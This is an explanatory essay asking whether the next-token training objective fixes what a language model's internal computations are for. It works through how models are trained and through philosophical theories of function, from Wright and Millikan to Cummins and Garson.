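# Whether a training objective fixes what a network's internal computations are for

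## What does it mean to call a language model autocomplete?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models with further training. Phone keyboards have long done something similar on a smaller scale by suggesting the next word or two, which is why critics call chatbots "glorified autocomplete". Kelsey Piper (2026), in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, lists "spicy autocomplete" and "word guessing program" among the variants.

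People who call a language model autocomplete usually reason that, because developers first train it to predict text, predicting text is all that anything inside it ever does. Whether this follows depends partly on what it means for a part of something to have a function, which philosophers disagree about, and partly on what experiments on the models show.

### Tokens, weights and layers

Text reaches a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describe byte-pair encoding, the usual method for building that vocabulary. It starts from single characters, replaces the most frequent adjacent pair with a new symbol, and repeats. In their example, "abcababc" becomes "dcddc" once d stands for "ab", and then "ede" once e stands for "dc". On a large body of web text, the method produces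 a vocabulary on the order of 10,000 tokens, and most common words get their own token. English needs roughly one token per word. Words in other languages break into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of a paper by Einstein.

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook gives a simplified example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

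A neural network turns the tokens into probabilities. It consists of a very large number of simple arithmetic units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and passes on a result. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The units are arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token in the text, computes new lists from them, and passes those to the next layer. The numbers in these lists are called activations and, unlike the weights, they differ from one text to another.

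Researchers who study the insides of networks look for features and circuits. A feature is a direction in the network's activations (a particular weighted sum of those numbers) that tracks some property of the text so far or the text to come, such as that the passage is in French or that a line is about to end. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. Many circuits include attention heads, which bring information from other tokens into the calculation for the current one. Jurafsky and Martin describe heads that link a direct object to its verb, such as "funds" to "plug" in a sentence about plugging mutual funds, and others that link "her" to an earlier "she". Developers choose how many layers and heads a network has, but they don't program these links, which form during training.

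### The objective

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training. Its objective, the quantity that training adjusts the network to improve, is the probability given to the token that actually comes next. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, developers write it as a loss, a number to push down:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The training loss is the average, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. At each position, the loss is zero if that probability is 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

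Suppose the training text contains "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", that "Warsaw" is a single token, and that the network gives it a probability of 0.5. With natural logarithms, this position contributes −log 0.5, or about 0.69, to the loss. If an adjustment raises the probability to 0.9, the contribution falls to about 0.11. If the probability had been 0.01, the contribution would have been about 4.6, so the loss is large when the network gives the correct token a very low probability. The loss at this position doesn't depend on how the network spreads the remaining probability. With 0.5 on "Warsaw", it would be 0.69 whether the other half were all on "Kraków" or all on "banana".

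Gradient descent adjusts the weights. For every weight in the network, it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss on the current batch of text, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It then repeats this with the next batch. Throughout pre-training, the network receives the true preceding text at every position, even where it gave the highest probability to a different token.

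The next-token objective is less short-sighted than its name suggests. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so its logarithm is the sum of theirs. Lowering the average next-token loss on a document is therefore the same as raising the probability of the whole document. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a technical paper on the internal activity of these models, sets out the objective for whole sequences first, then splits it into single steps. The calculations for one token also feed into the predictions for every token after it. As the blogger Boris the Brave points out in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026), training can therefore favour a structure that doesn't help predict the very next token if it helps with many later ones.

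More important for the autocomplete argument, the formula has no term for anything inside the network. The weights affect the loss only through $p$, so two networks that give the same probabilities get the same loss, however differently they compute them.

Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages of training that current models go through after pretraining. In instruction tuning, developers keep the pretraining loss but train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, they train it towards whichever of two responses a judge preferred. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, they score its attempts at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and train it towards higher scores.

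Piper shows how much a model with only pre-training differs from the finished product by asking GPT-2, a small pre-trained model from 2019, who was president in 1880. It continued the sentence with invented history and never gave a name. GPT-2 is a weak model, as Piper admits, and the contrast is a little unfair to pre-training because, as Jurafsky and Martin note, a purely predictive model can produce "Charles" and then "Darwin" if the prompt formats a question about *The Origin of Species* like a question-and-answer web page.

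### Three senses of "next-token prediction"

The phrase has at least three uses, and a good deal of the quarrel over autocomplete comes from sliding between them.

- The training objective: in pre-training, gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the actual next token.
- The form of the output: the finished model puts out probabilities for one token at a time.
- A claim about the inside: estimating the next token is all that the parts of the network do.

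The form of the output is almost independent of the objective. A network with random weights, before any training at all, already puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Dalvi (2025), in *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word*, makes the matching point about the other end of training: whatever developers train the model for, tokens go in and a distribution over tokens comes out. So when a reader replied to Piper's article that language models are next-token predictors at every stage of production, the reader was right about the output. (Right about nearly all of them, anyway. Baptista and colleagues also describe diffusion language models, which work on a whole sequence at once.)

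The word "prediction" describes a language model's training objective better than its output. In pre-training, the text already contains the next token, so the network's probabilities can be good or bad guesses at it. When a chatbot writes a reply, there is no existing next token to guess. The program samples one from the network's probabilities and adds it to the reply.

A language model outputs one token at a time, but that doesn't imply that the computation behind the output also proceeds one token at a time. Boris the Brave compares this to a car journey, which a driver has to make one turn at a time whether or not they have a route in mind.

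The first two senses can be true of a network without settling whether the third is. Suppose two networks are pre-trained on text full of sums of two numbers below one hundred. One has stored the answers to all 10,000 such sums separately, like a printed table. The other has a circuit that adds the units, carries where necessary, and adds the tens. After "Nine plus nine makes", both give "eighteen" a probability of 0.9. They have the same objective, the same loss of 0.11 at that position, and the same form of output, but only the second has a part that carries the one.

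An experimenter could tell the two networks apart by ablation, which means switching off a part of a network, or replacing its activity, to see what changes in the output. Ablating the carrying part of the second network would spoil all the sums that need a carry and no others, while ablating one stored answer in the first would spoil one sum. Testing both networks on three-digit sums would probably distinguish them too. Real networks are seldom this tidy, and one network can mix both methods. But nobody could tell which method a network uses from the formula for the loss, or from the fact that the answer came out as one token.

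With less orderly text, too, a network could arrive at the same prediction in different ways. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) uses the example of a doctor's note that a patient "presents with a cough and then", followed by a blank. A network might fill in a fever because the words "cough" and "fever" tend to occur near each other, or because it has something like a theory of the disease. The newsletter also argues that the demand for ever better predictions eventually pushes a network from loose association to the theory. This claim about what training produces needs evidence beyond the example.

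### The disputed inference

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, describe their target as the view that predicting the next token is what these models do "when we are being hard-nosed and serious". They cite the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who calls it an engineering fact. They also keep the view apart from the better-known charge that language models are "stochastic parrots", which comes from Emily Bender and colleagues and concerns whether a model has any grasp of what its words mean. Spelled out for the parts of a network, the reasoning runs:

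1. Developers trained the network only to predict tokens.
2. So its parts exist only because they helped prediction.
3. So predicting tokens is all that they do.

Calling a language model "just a next-token predictor" is persuasive partly because it names a task. A reductionist could go further and say that the network merely multiplies numbers, but hardly anybody settles for that description. Grzankowski and colleagues explain this by saying that training gave the multiplication a task. If they are right, people who say "just a next-token predictor" are already relying on a system's history to say what it does. The dispute is over how much about the system's function that history determines.

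The same paper objects that the label explains too little. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, so token prediction alone cannot explain why the first is good at questions about pitchers and bad at questions about eggs. A defender of the label can answer that the training text explains the difference, which seems a fair reply for this pair of models. The reply is weaker for the two adding networks, which were trained on the same text.

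Step 1 is false of any current chatbot because chatbots are trained further after pre-training, and Dalvi, Boris the Brave and Piper all rely heavily on this point. This reply is weaker than it looks. Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pre-training and can involve very little text. Dalvi gives about 250 million tokens for FLAN, an early instruction-tuned model, compared with 2.49 trillion for its pre-training. A defender can also restrict the argument to models that have only been pre-trained, or replace "predict tokens" with "predict tokens and earn reward" and make the same argument. Evidence that later training changes what the existing parts are for would damage the argument more.

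Step 2 is a causal claim. It requires that gradient descent keeps parts of a network because of their effects, roughly as natural selection keeps organs, and that no part is a by-product of selection for something else. Checking this for a given feature would mean tracing the feature back to the part of the training signal that produced it, and it is far from clear that anyone can do this.

Most of the philosophical problems are in step 3, which infers what a part does from why it is there. Whether this inference holds depends on whether a part's function is the effect that led training to keep it or the contribution it makes now. It also depends on whether a part kept because it improves prediction can have a narrower function of its own, such as carrying the one when adding numbers. Ablation and similar experiments bear directly on this step, as does the question of how much of a network's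 computation the objective determines.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts something close to step 2 but rejects step 3. He argues that evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person working through a maths problem is not thinking about either. This example seriously weakens the bare inference, because the history is as described and the conclusion looks wrong. But it cannot show what any particular network contains, since the network with the stored table of sums was also trained on prediction.

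The three steps alone don't show that the system understands nothing, though people often add that conclusion as a fourth step. It also needs a premise about what understanding requires.

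## What makes it true that a part is for something?

A healthy human heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound with every beat. Biologists call pumping its function and the sound a side effect. Usefulness doesn't explain the difference, because the sound also helps people survive by letting doctors diagnose illness. Philosophers have mostly tried to explain it either by the history that led to hearts being there or by what a heart now contributes to the body around it. The choice matters for the autocomplete argument, which infers what a network's parts do from why they are there.

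### Functions from history

Larry Wright reshaped the debate in 1973 with an analysis short enough to fit on two lines. The function of X is Z if and only if:

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

People have hearts because hearts pump blood, and hearts pump blood as a result of being there. Thumping also results from having a heart, but it isn't why hearts are there, so by this test it isn't their function. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright with insisting on the difference between a function and a lucky benefit, which ruled out earlier analyses that counted any contribution to a goal as a function.

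An effect can't bring about its own cause, so the "because" needs explaining. Garson uses the example of zebra stripes, which deter biting flies. Today's zebras have stripes because their ancestors' stripes kept flies off, which helped those ancestors leave more offspring than plain zebras and pass the stripes on. Philosophers call an account etiological if it bases a part's function on this kind of causal history.

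Under Wright's wording, too many effects count as functions. Godfrey-Smith adapts a counterexample from Christopher Boorse, in which a small rock holds up a larger one in a fast stream. The current would wash the small rock away if it weren't holding up the larger one, so it is there because it does this. Yet hardly anybody would call this its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a man gripping an electrified pole, whose grip lets through the current that stops him from letting go. The same entry notes that Wright's consequence condition makes malfunction hard to understand, since pumping isn't a consequence of a heart that can't pump.

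Ruth Millikan's solution, in the 1984 book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*, was to restrict functions to things with the right kind of ancestry. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rough version of the definition. A thing can have F as its "proper function" by either of two routes:

- **Copying.** It is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier things that actually did F, partly thanks to the properties it has inherited from them, and it exists because they did F.
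- **Production.** It comes from a device that has F as its own proper function, and that normally gets F done by making things of this sort.

A heart gets its function from its history as a copy of earlier hearts. A can opener of an entirely new design has no such ancestors, but on Millikan's account it can get a function from its inventor's intention to open cans, because intentions have proper functions too. The small rock in the stream has neither kind of history, so on this account it has no function.

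Neander (1991) defends a narrower definition for the parts of organisms in *Functions as Selected Effects*. A part's proper function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their success in passing on genes, through their own offspring and other relatives) and so caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. Philosophers often call this a selected-effect function.

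An obvious objection to the selected-effect account is that William Harvey discovered what the heart is for in the seventeenth century, knowing nothing of natural selection. Millikan answers that the definition is meant to identify what functions are, as chemists identified water as H₂O, and not to describe what people have in mind when they talk about functions. Neander thinks this concedes too much, and defends the account as an analysis of the concept biologists use.

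People who accept the general approach disagree about its limits. Garson would drop the requirement of copying. On his view, a brain cell could gain a function by outlasting other cells because of what it does. There is also a long-running dispute over whether a frog's tongue-flick is for catching flies or for catching small dark moving things.

### Functions from present contribution

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejects the assumption that naming a part's function explains why the part is there. One example is the contractile vacuole, a small sac that single-celled organisms in fresh water use to expel the excess water that seeps in. Some marine species also have the vacuole, although they tend to lose water to their surroundings. Whether an organism has one depends on the genes it inherits, and mutations change those genes regardless of what vacuoles do. Selection can eliminate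 organisms with bad genes, but it can't change the genes an organism has. So Cummins thinks selection explains why organisms with vacuoles still exist, but not why those organisms have vacuoles.

Etiological theorists can accept most of this. Garson holds that function statements help explain why a trait is present in a population at all, even if it is rare, and past selection for the trait can be part of the cause of its presence. The reply seems sound for populations, but it means that the function of the heart does not, strictly, explain how any one person came to have a heart.

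What functions do explain, according to Cummins, is how a larger system manages to do something. An assembly line can produce a car because each worker or machine along it can do some simpler job, and because the jobs happen in a certain order. Each worker can also do many other things, such as whistle, but the worker's function on the line is the job that helps explain the finished car. Cummins's definition makes this exact. The function of x in a system s is to φ, relative to an analysis A of the system's capacity to ψ, if and only if:

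- x is capable of φ-ing in s, and
- A appropriately and adequately accounts for the capacity of s to ψ, in part by appealing to the capacity of x to φ in s.

For the heart, φ is pumping and ψ is the circulatory system's transport of food, oxygen and wastes. For the network that adds two numbers, φ is carrying the one and ψ is adding. The definition does not involve selection, design or the past. Philosophers now call these causal-role functions.

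Without some restriction, this account would count far too many effects as functions. Cummins gives a deliberately silly example in which each part of the circulatory system makes its own noise, the noises add up to a "circulatory noise", and the heart explains why the whole throbs. This analysis is true, but Cummins argues that an analysis is worth giving to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the system's capacity and different in kind from it, and that the organisation linking them is complex. Explaining a noise by smaller noises does badly on all three criteria, whereas explaining how a machine solves logic problems by its ability to store ones and zeros does very well.

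Cummins concedes that this makes talk of functions a matter of degree. It also makes a part's function depend on what an investigator is trying to explain. If a psychological disposition depended on hearing a regular thump, the heart would function as a noise-maker in an analysis of that disposition, and Cummins doesn't find this odd.

### Where the accounts disagree

An ordinary healthy heart is for pumping on both the etiological and causal-role accounts. The accounts differ on what a part is for when it fails, helps by luck, changes use over time, or has no past.

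A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still what it is supposed to do. The etiological account fits such malfunctions well, because a heart's ancestry doesn't change when the heart fails. On Cummins's definition, a part must be able to do something for that to be its function, so a heart that can't pump seems to have lost that function and therefore can't be failing at it.

Godfrey-Smith thinks a defender of Cummins can account for malfunction. If other hearts pump, and their pumping explains circulation, then a heart that can't pump is malfunctioning. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* likewise argues that the usual objection to Cummins about malfunction is deeply flawed. But Millikan had already attacked the appeal to typical cases, since a typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate and still be a mating display. Resemblance to working examples doesn't help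 much either, because a can opener built on a new principle might neither resemble any earlier can opener nor open cans.

The etiological account has a smaller difficulty with defective parts. If something is a heart because it does what selection favoured, then an organ that can't pump would not be a heart, and so could not be a defective one. The natural solution is to say that descent makes the organ a heart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Neander and Alex Rosenberg propose first tracing the line of inherited traits, then dividing it wherever selection for a given effect starts or stops.

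**Accidental benefits and by-products.** Godfrey-Smith takes an example from the biologist Richard Levins. Heat makes many invertebrates develop faster and end up smaller as adults. Fruit flies need to be larger where the air is dry, because larger flies lose moisture more slowly. In one Middle Eastern population, the hot places are also humid, so the flies are small where that does no harm and large where they need to be. Around Puerto Rico, the hot places are dry, so the same effect of heat works against the flies.

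The chemistry of the Middle Eastern flies is an unavoidable feature of their metabolism that happens to suit the local weather, so it would be strange to say that its function is to protect them from drying out. Godfrey-Smith concludes that it has no etiological function. On Cummins's account, it has a function in both populations, since it helps explain how the flies' size responds to their surroundings. A defender can rightly reply that a causal-role function was never supposed to be a benefit, but this doesn't explain the difference between luck and adaptation.

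Not all intuitions about luck favour historical accounts of function, though. Philip Kitcher, whose views Godfrey-Smith discusses, imagines a screw that falls into a machine and makes an electrical or mechanical connection that the designer never realised was necessary. Kitcher says that the screw has the function of making the connection, and many mechanics would agree. Millikan can reply that the screw *functions as* a connector, as a rock on a desk functions as a paperweight, but that connecting isn't *the function of* the screw.

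The heart's sound is a by-product, a trait that exists because of selection for something else. On the etiological account it has no function, even though doctors listen to it. On the causal-role account it usually has none either, but only because no serious explanation of a bodily capacity uses it. The etiological conclusion is more secure here because it doesn't depend on what anyone is currently trying to explain.

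The simplest etiological account goes wrong when an organ outlives its use. Selection favoured the forelimbs of an emu's ancestors because they enabled flight, but it would be odd to say that an emu's stubby wings are for flying. On Cummins's account, they don't have that function because emus can't fly. *Sex and Death* (Sterelny and Griffiths 1999) makes a similar point about the human appendix, which it describes as an adaptation for digesting cellulose that no longer benefits people.

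Godfrey-Smith replies that only recent selection counts. The effect that established a trait may differ from the effect that has maintained it recently, and the trait's function is the recent one. On this view, emu wings lose the function of flight some time after selection for flight stops. This deals with most vestiges, but it needs a supplement for traits that no longer vary, because selection can't favour one variant over another when there is only one. Peter Schwartz suggested that such a trait keeps its function for as long as it stays useful.

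Pigeons are a harder case for the revised view. Cummins imagines that flying stops helping them survive, perhaps because food is plentiful and predators are gone. Their wings would still explain how they fly, and most people would still say that the wings are for flying. If selection for flight had ended long enough ago, an etiological theorist would have to deny that the wings are for flying, or say only that they function as flying equipment.

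Co-option occurs when an existing part is put to a new use. Penguins, for example, swim with forelimbs that their ancestors used for flight. The forelimbs had a causal-role function in swimming as soon as they contributed to it, but they acquired an etiological function for swimming only after selection had maintained them for that contribution. This delay seems acceptable for penguins, but it is awkward for a beneficial mutation, which on the etiological account has no function in the first animal to carry it, even if it saves that animal's life. Millikan (2002), in *Biofunctions*, classes co-opted traits and useful by-products as having Cummins's kind of function.

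**A being with no history.** In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson, and by chance turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. Davidson asked whether this "Swampman" could think or mean anything, but the example also applies to organs. Swampman's heart pumps blood exactly as Davidson's did. On Cummins's account it therefore has the same function, but on Millikan's it has none, because it is not a copy of earlier hearts and nothing with a function produced it.

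Most people side with Cummins on this. Millikan, who discusses a similar accidental double of the reader, takes the unpopular view that the double's heart has no function, and compares it to fool's gold because it has all the marks by which people recognise functions. Millikan argues that in the real world, nothing so well organised for its own survival has ever turned up without a history of selection. Good organisation is therefore a reliable sign of function, as red litmus paper is of acid, but it isn't the definition of function.

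This objection does not refute the etiological account as a theory of what functions are in the actual world. But the account still has a consequence that is hard to accept. Millikan says that none of the double's parts could be defective, so if its heart stopped after a week, nothing would have malfunctioned.

### How much of the human genome is functional?

In September 2012 biologists argued publicly over the same distinction. ENCODE was an international project to identify all the functional elements in human DNA. It analysed 1,640 data sets covering 147 cell types, according to *Genomic and Epigenomic Insights into Nutrition and Brain Disorders*. Its researchers announced that 80.4% of the genome was functional, although most biologists had believed for decades that the majority of it was "junk".

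The 80% figure depended on what the researchers counted as functional. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* explains that a region qualified if a cell copies it into RNA, if certain regulatory proteins attach to it, or if it has particular chemical marks or packaging. The same paper puts the share of the genome under purifying selection, which removes harmful mutations, at 3 to 15%. In a genome of roughly three billion letters, about 2.4 billion are functional by the first measure and 90 to 450 million by the second.

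*On causal roles and selected effects* makes two objections. First, the ENCODE researchers chose their signs of function by looking at what undoubtedly functional genes have in common. But if all functional genes show an activity, it doesn't follow that everything showing it is functional, particularly in a cell, where proteins attach to DNA by accident and some copying into RNA is noise. Second, causing something isn't the same as having it as a function. Certain repeated three-letter sequences help cause Huntington's disease, but nobody thinks that is their function. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* compares ENCODE's reasoning to saying, after a car hits a pedestrian, that the bonnet's function was to harm the pedestrian and the pedestrian's function was to dent the bonnet.

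Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing between "Function" and "Effect" in Genome Biology*, recommend reserving the word "function" for selected effects. They argue that all structures in the genome have effects but only some have functions. A function in this strict sense will often be difficult or impossible to establish, but they don't think this entitles biologists to assume one.

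Mattick and Dinger (2013) defend the high figure in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*. Estimates of selection compare DNA sequences with others that researchers assume have no function. Mattick and Dinger consider this circular, since the comparison sequences might have functions. They add that regulatory DNA can change considerably as it evolves and still keep its function, so a lack of conservation is weaker evidence against function than critics suppose. These are reasonable objections to measurements of selection, and they would allow the true share to be higher than 15%, but they don't show that biochemical activity is itself a selected effect.

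ENCODE's 80% figure was a count of activities, which is a lower standard than either philosophical account sets. Critics often describe it as a count of causal-role functions, which is unfair to Cummins. Suppose that a cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA and promptly destroys the RNA. The DNA has been active, but it has a causal-role function only if that activity helps to explain some capacity of the cell, and noise doesn't. The project's later definition is closer to Cummins's. In *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* (2020), functional elements include biochemical activities "with mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation".

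Biologists haven't settled the argument. *Genomic indicators of gene function* sets out the two sides and recommends combining biochemical and evolutionary evidence. A similar mistake is easy to make with neural networks, where a unit may activate whenever a text mentions Paris without affecting anything the network writes.

### Two questions about function

Godfrey-Smith holds, as many now do, that the etiological and causal-role accounts are both right because they answer different questions. Myelin, the fatty sheath around some brain cells, lets signals travel efficiently over long distances. A biologist who calls this its function may be explaining why brains contain myelin or how a brain performs complex tasks. The biologist would name the same effect in either case, but would need different evidence to support each explanation.

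The etiological and causal-role accounts can assign opposite functions to the same part. Suppose selection preserved a stretch of DNA because it restrained cell division, and a mutation in it now drives a tumour. Its etiological function is to restrain cell division, but for an oncologist studying how the tumour grows, its causal-role function is to promote it. Godfrey-Smith, who asks that "no philosopher join what science has put asunder", sees no contradiction here and so no reason to look for one concept behind both uses of "function".

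Kitcher tried to join them through the idea of design, proposing that a part has a function if it contributes to the working of a system that selection or human intention has designed, even if the part itself has no history of selection. On this view, rocks that happen to widen a river delta have no function. Godfrey-Smith objects that the proposal still gives the lucky flies' chemistry a function, and so loses the distinction between adaptation and luck.

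Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, connects the two accounts without merging them. If biologists use Cummins's method to explain the fitness of an organism's ancestors, the functions they find for a trait are its proper functions, so history enters through the choice of which organisms and which capacities to explain.

Pluralism of this kind is a problem for the autocomplete argument as it is usually put, because on Cummins's account, the origin of a network's parts can't establish that all they do is predict tokens. A defender could conclude instead that prediction is all the parts are *for*, in the etiological sense, but would then need to show that training is the kind of process that gives parts such functions.

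A smaller group of accounts ties function to the present goals or survival of the whole system. Boorse defines a part's function as its statistically typical contribution to survival and reproduction. In *Functions*, Bigelow and Pargetter describe their theory as related to these goal theories, but they base a part's function on its present tendency to succeed under selection, regardless of its past. Other philosophers base function on self-maintenance. On their view, the heart's function is to pump because pumping keeps the body alive, and the body in turn keeps the heart alive.

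All of these views give Swampman's heart a function without giving one to every rock in a river delta. But they also tend to count a lucky benefit as a function as soon as it becomes reliable, which Wright's analysis was meant to prevent. They also may not extend far to language models. A model's parts do nothing to repair or sustain one another, so on the self-maintenance view they seem to have no functions.

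## Does training give functions to the parts of a network, as natural selection gives them to organs?

On the etiological account, hearts are for pumping because pumping is what led to there being more hearts. To say in the same sense that a network's parts are for predicting tokens, someone has to show that gradient descent does for weights and circuits what natural selection did for hearts. Biologists usually say that natural selection requires four things:

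- a population of similar individuals
- variation among them
- reproduction, with offspring that resemble their parents
- differential success, so that some variants leave more offspring because of how they differ

The evolution of zebra stripes involved all four. Training looks rather different.

### One step of gradient descent

Take a network with two weights that only has to choose between the tokens "rain" and "sun". The weight $w_1$ counts if the text so far contains the word "clouds", and $w_2$ counts if it contains "umbrella". The network adds up the weights that count to get a score $z$, and gives "rain" the probability

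$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose $w_1$ is 0.5, $w_2$ is −0.5, the text contains both words, and the next token is "rain". The score is 0, the probability is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. For each weight, the slope of the loss is $p - 1$, or −0.5, so raising either weight would lower the loss. With a step size of 0.4, gradient descent adds 0.2 to both, which makes them 0.7 and −0.3. The score rises to 0.4 and the probability to 0.60, and the loss falls to 0.51. If the text hadn't mentioned an umbrella, the slope for $w_2$ would have been zero and $w_2$ wouldn't have changed.

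Natural selection acts on a population of variants, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single network here. It calculates the slope of the loss for each weight and moves both weights at once in the direction that lowers the loss. This includes $w_2$, which had been pushing the prediction towards "sun". Neither weight is eliminated or copied. A procedure closer to natural selection would make a hundred copies of the network, change their weights at random, copy the ten with the lowest loss, and repeat. Programmers can train small networks this way, but it is usually far too slow for large ones.

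Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, identify directed change as the crucial difference between training and natural selection, but argue that it doesn't matter for theories of function. They seem to be right, because an etiological function depends on why a part stayed, not on how it first arose. Even if most mutations in fish had been useful, fish eyes would still be for seeing.

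The lack of reproduction is also less of an obstacle than it seems. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, sets out Millikan's test for copying, under which B is a copy of A if B resembles A because of how A was, and would have differed accordingly if A had been different. A photocopy passes this test, but a child's left arm is not a copy of a parent's, because the child of two people who lost their left arms in childhood is still born with two arms. A weight after a training step is more or less a copy of the weight before it. Had $w_1$ started at 0.6 instead of 0.5, it would have ended at 0.79 instead of 0.70.

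But the Earth's orbit also passes this test, since the planet's position and speed this year depend on its position and speed last year. Millikan therefore also requires selection: things with a certain character must have performed the function more often than things without it, and this must help to explain why things with that character exist now. Training has trouble meeting this requirement. A defender could treat the network's earlier states as the things without the character, since an adding network gets more sums wrong before it has a circuit for carrying. But training changed a single network, and no network with the circuit outbred one without it.

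An etiological function also has to be something that a part really did, but gradient descent raised $w_1$ because a higher $w_1$ *would* lower the loss, before any higher $w_1$ had done so. Later steps can supply the missing history, because gradient descent lowers the weight again if it hurts predictions on later batches of text and keeps it if it helps. A part that survives thousands of steps therefore usually owes its survival to effects it has had. But not every part of a trained network is there because it helped prediction, since a part with no effect on the output has a slope of zero and gradient descent leaves it alone.

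### Retention without reproduction

Garson's version of the etiological account, which does not require copying, looks more promising for networks. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016) defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or retention within a population.

The main example comes from experiments on kittens in the 1960s. When researchers covered one of a newborn kitten's eyes, most cells in its visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye within a few months, and they didn't recover when the patch came off. When the researchers covered both eyes, the cells went on responding to both. They concluded that disuse alone didn't explain the change, and that connections from the open eye had displaced those from the closed one. On Garson's account, the surviving connections have the function of carrying visual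 information because doing so led the brain to keep them.

Garson argues that people accept the selected-effect account because it explains why a trait is there, distinguishes functions from lucky accidents, and allows for malfunction. Retention does all of this too, so Garson considers the requirement of copying arbitrary. But Garson offers this as a theory of biological function and doesn't claim that it covers artefacts, so applying it to a language model extends the theory.

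An obvious objection is that retention is too common to give things functions. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but hardness isn't a function of rocks. Garson first replied that rocks on a beach are not a population because one rock's erosion has no effect on another's. Critics then described rocks piled up so that they grind against one another, and later rocks in a tumbler. Garson now requires that the members of a population be of the same type and affect one another's prospects by using a common resource, like animals at a water hole. This excludes rocks in a tumbler, which damage one another but don't use up anything the others need.

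This condition also rules out some kinds of learning as a source of new functions. Under Hebb's rule, the connection between two brain cells gets stronger when one cell often activates the other. Garson argues that this alone doesn't create new functions, because no connection is strengthened at another's expense.

### Do the parts of a network compete?

The connections in a kitten's brain compete for cells in the visual cortex. It is less clear what a network's weights could compete for, since training leaves their number unchanged.

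The best candidate is the remaining error. If both weights in the rain network start at 0, the slope for $w_2$ is −0.5, and one step raises it by 0.2. If $w_1$ has already reached 2.2, the network gives "rain" a probability of 0.90 before $w_2$ contributes anything, so the slope for $w_2$ is only −0.1 and one step raises it by 0.04. Error that one weight has already removed can no longer strengthen the other, which is fairly close to what Garson asks for.

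A weight that loses this race stays small but doesn't disappear. Training comes closer to eliminating it when the procedure also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. The weight then fades unless the updates that reduce the error keep restoring it.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues in which one structure seems to replace another. A small network learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. At first it memorised examples, so it got all the training sums right but did badly on new ones. After 10,000 passes through the training data, it had developed a general method, which places the numbers on a circle and adds them there, and it was accurate on new sums. It then lost the memorised answers. The training procedure included weight decay, so a natural explanation is that, once the general method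 had removed the error, nothing reinforced the memorised answers and weight decay erased them. On this explanation, the general method outlasted the memorised answers because it removed the error.

Networks therefore meet Garson's condition to some degree, which may be enough, since Garson is open to the idea that functions come in degrees. But then whether a circuit has a function would depend partly on whether the programmers switched on weight decay, which is a little odd. It also isn't clear how many features and circuits there are, or which of them are rivals, because they overlap and share weights. Two weights are at least things of the same type, much like two connections in a brain.

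### Is learning a kind of selection at all?

Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, apply the idea to learning from reward. They imagine a rat in a new place where red things are edible and blue things aren't. One of the rat's brain cells responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third cell that triggers eating. If the connection from the "red" cell survives because trying red things brings food, and the connection from the "blue" cell disappears, the surviving connection has the function of causing the rat to eat. It can have this function even if none of the rat's ancestors ever met such objects.

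In 2008 Justine Kingsbury argued that learning of this sort isn't selection, because selection requires things that form lineages and reproduce with differing success. Someone who considers two hypotheses and drops one has sorted them, but the remaining hypothesis hasn't reproduced. On this view, gradient descent doesn't give functions to weights, because weights don't reproduce either.

Garson and Papineau answer that the rocks go through a single round of sorting, while natural selection is cumulative, with later adaptations building on earlier ones. Gradient descent easily meets this standard because each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one. However, Garson and Papineau don't insist that selection be cumulative, since a moth's dark wings can be for camouflage after a simple change in colour.

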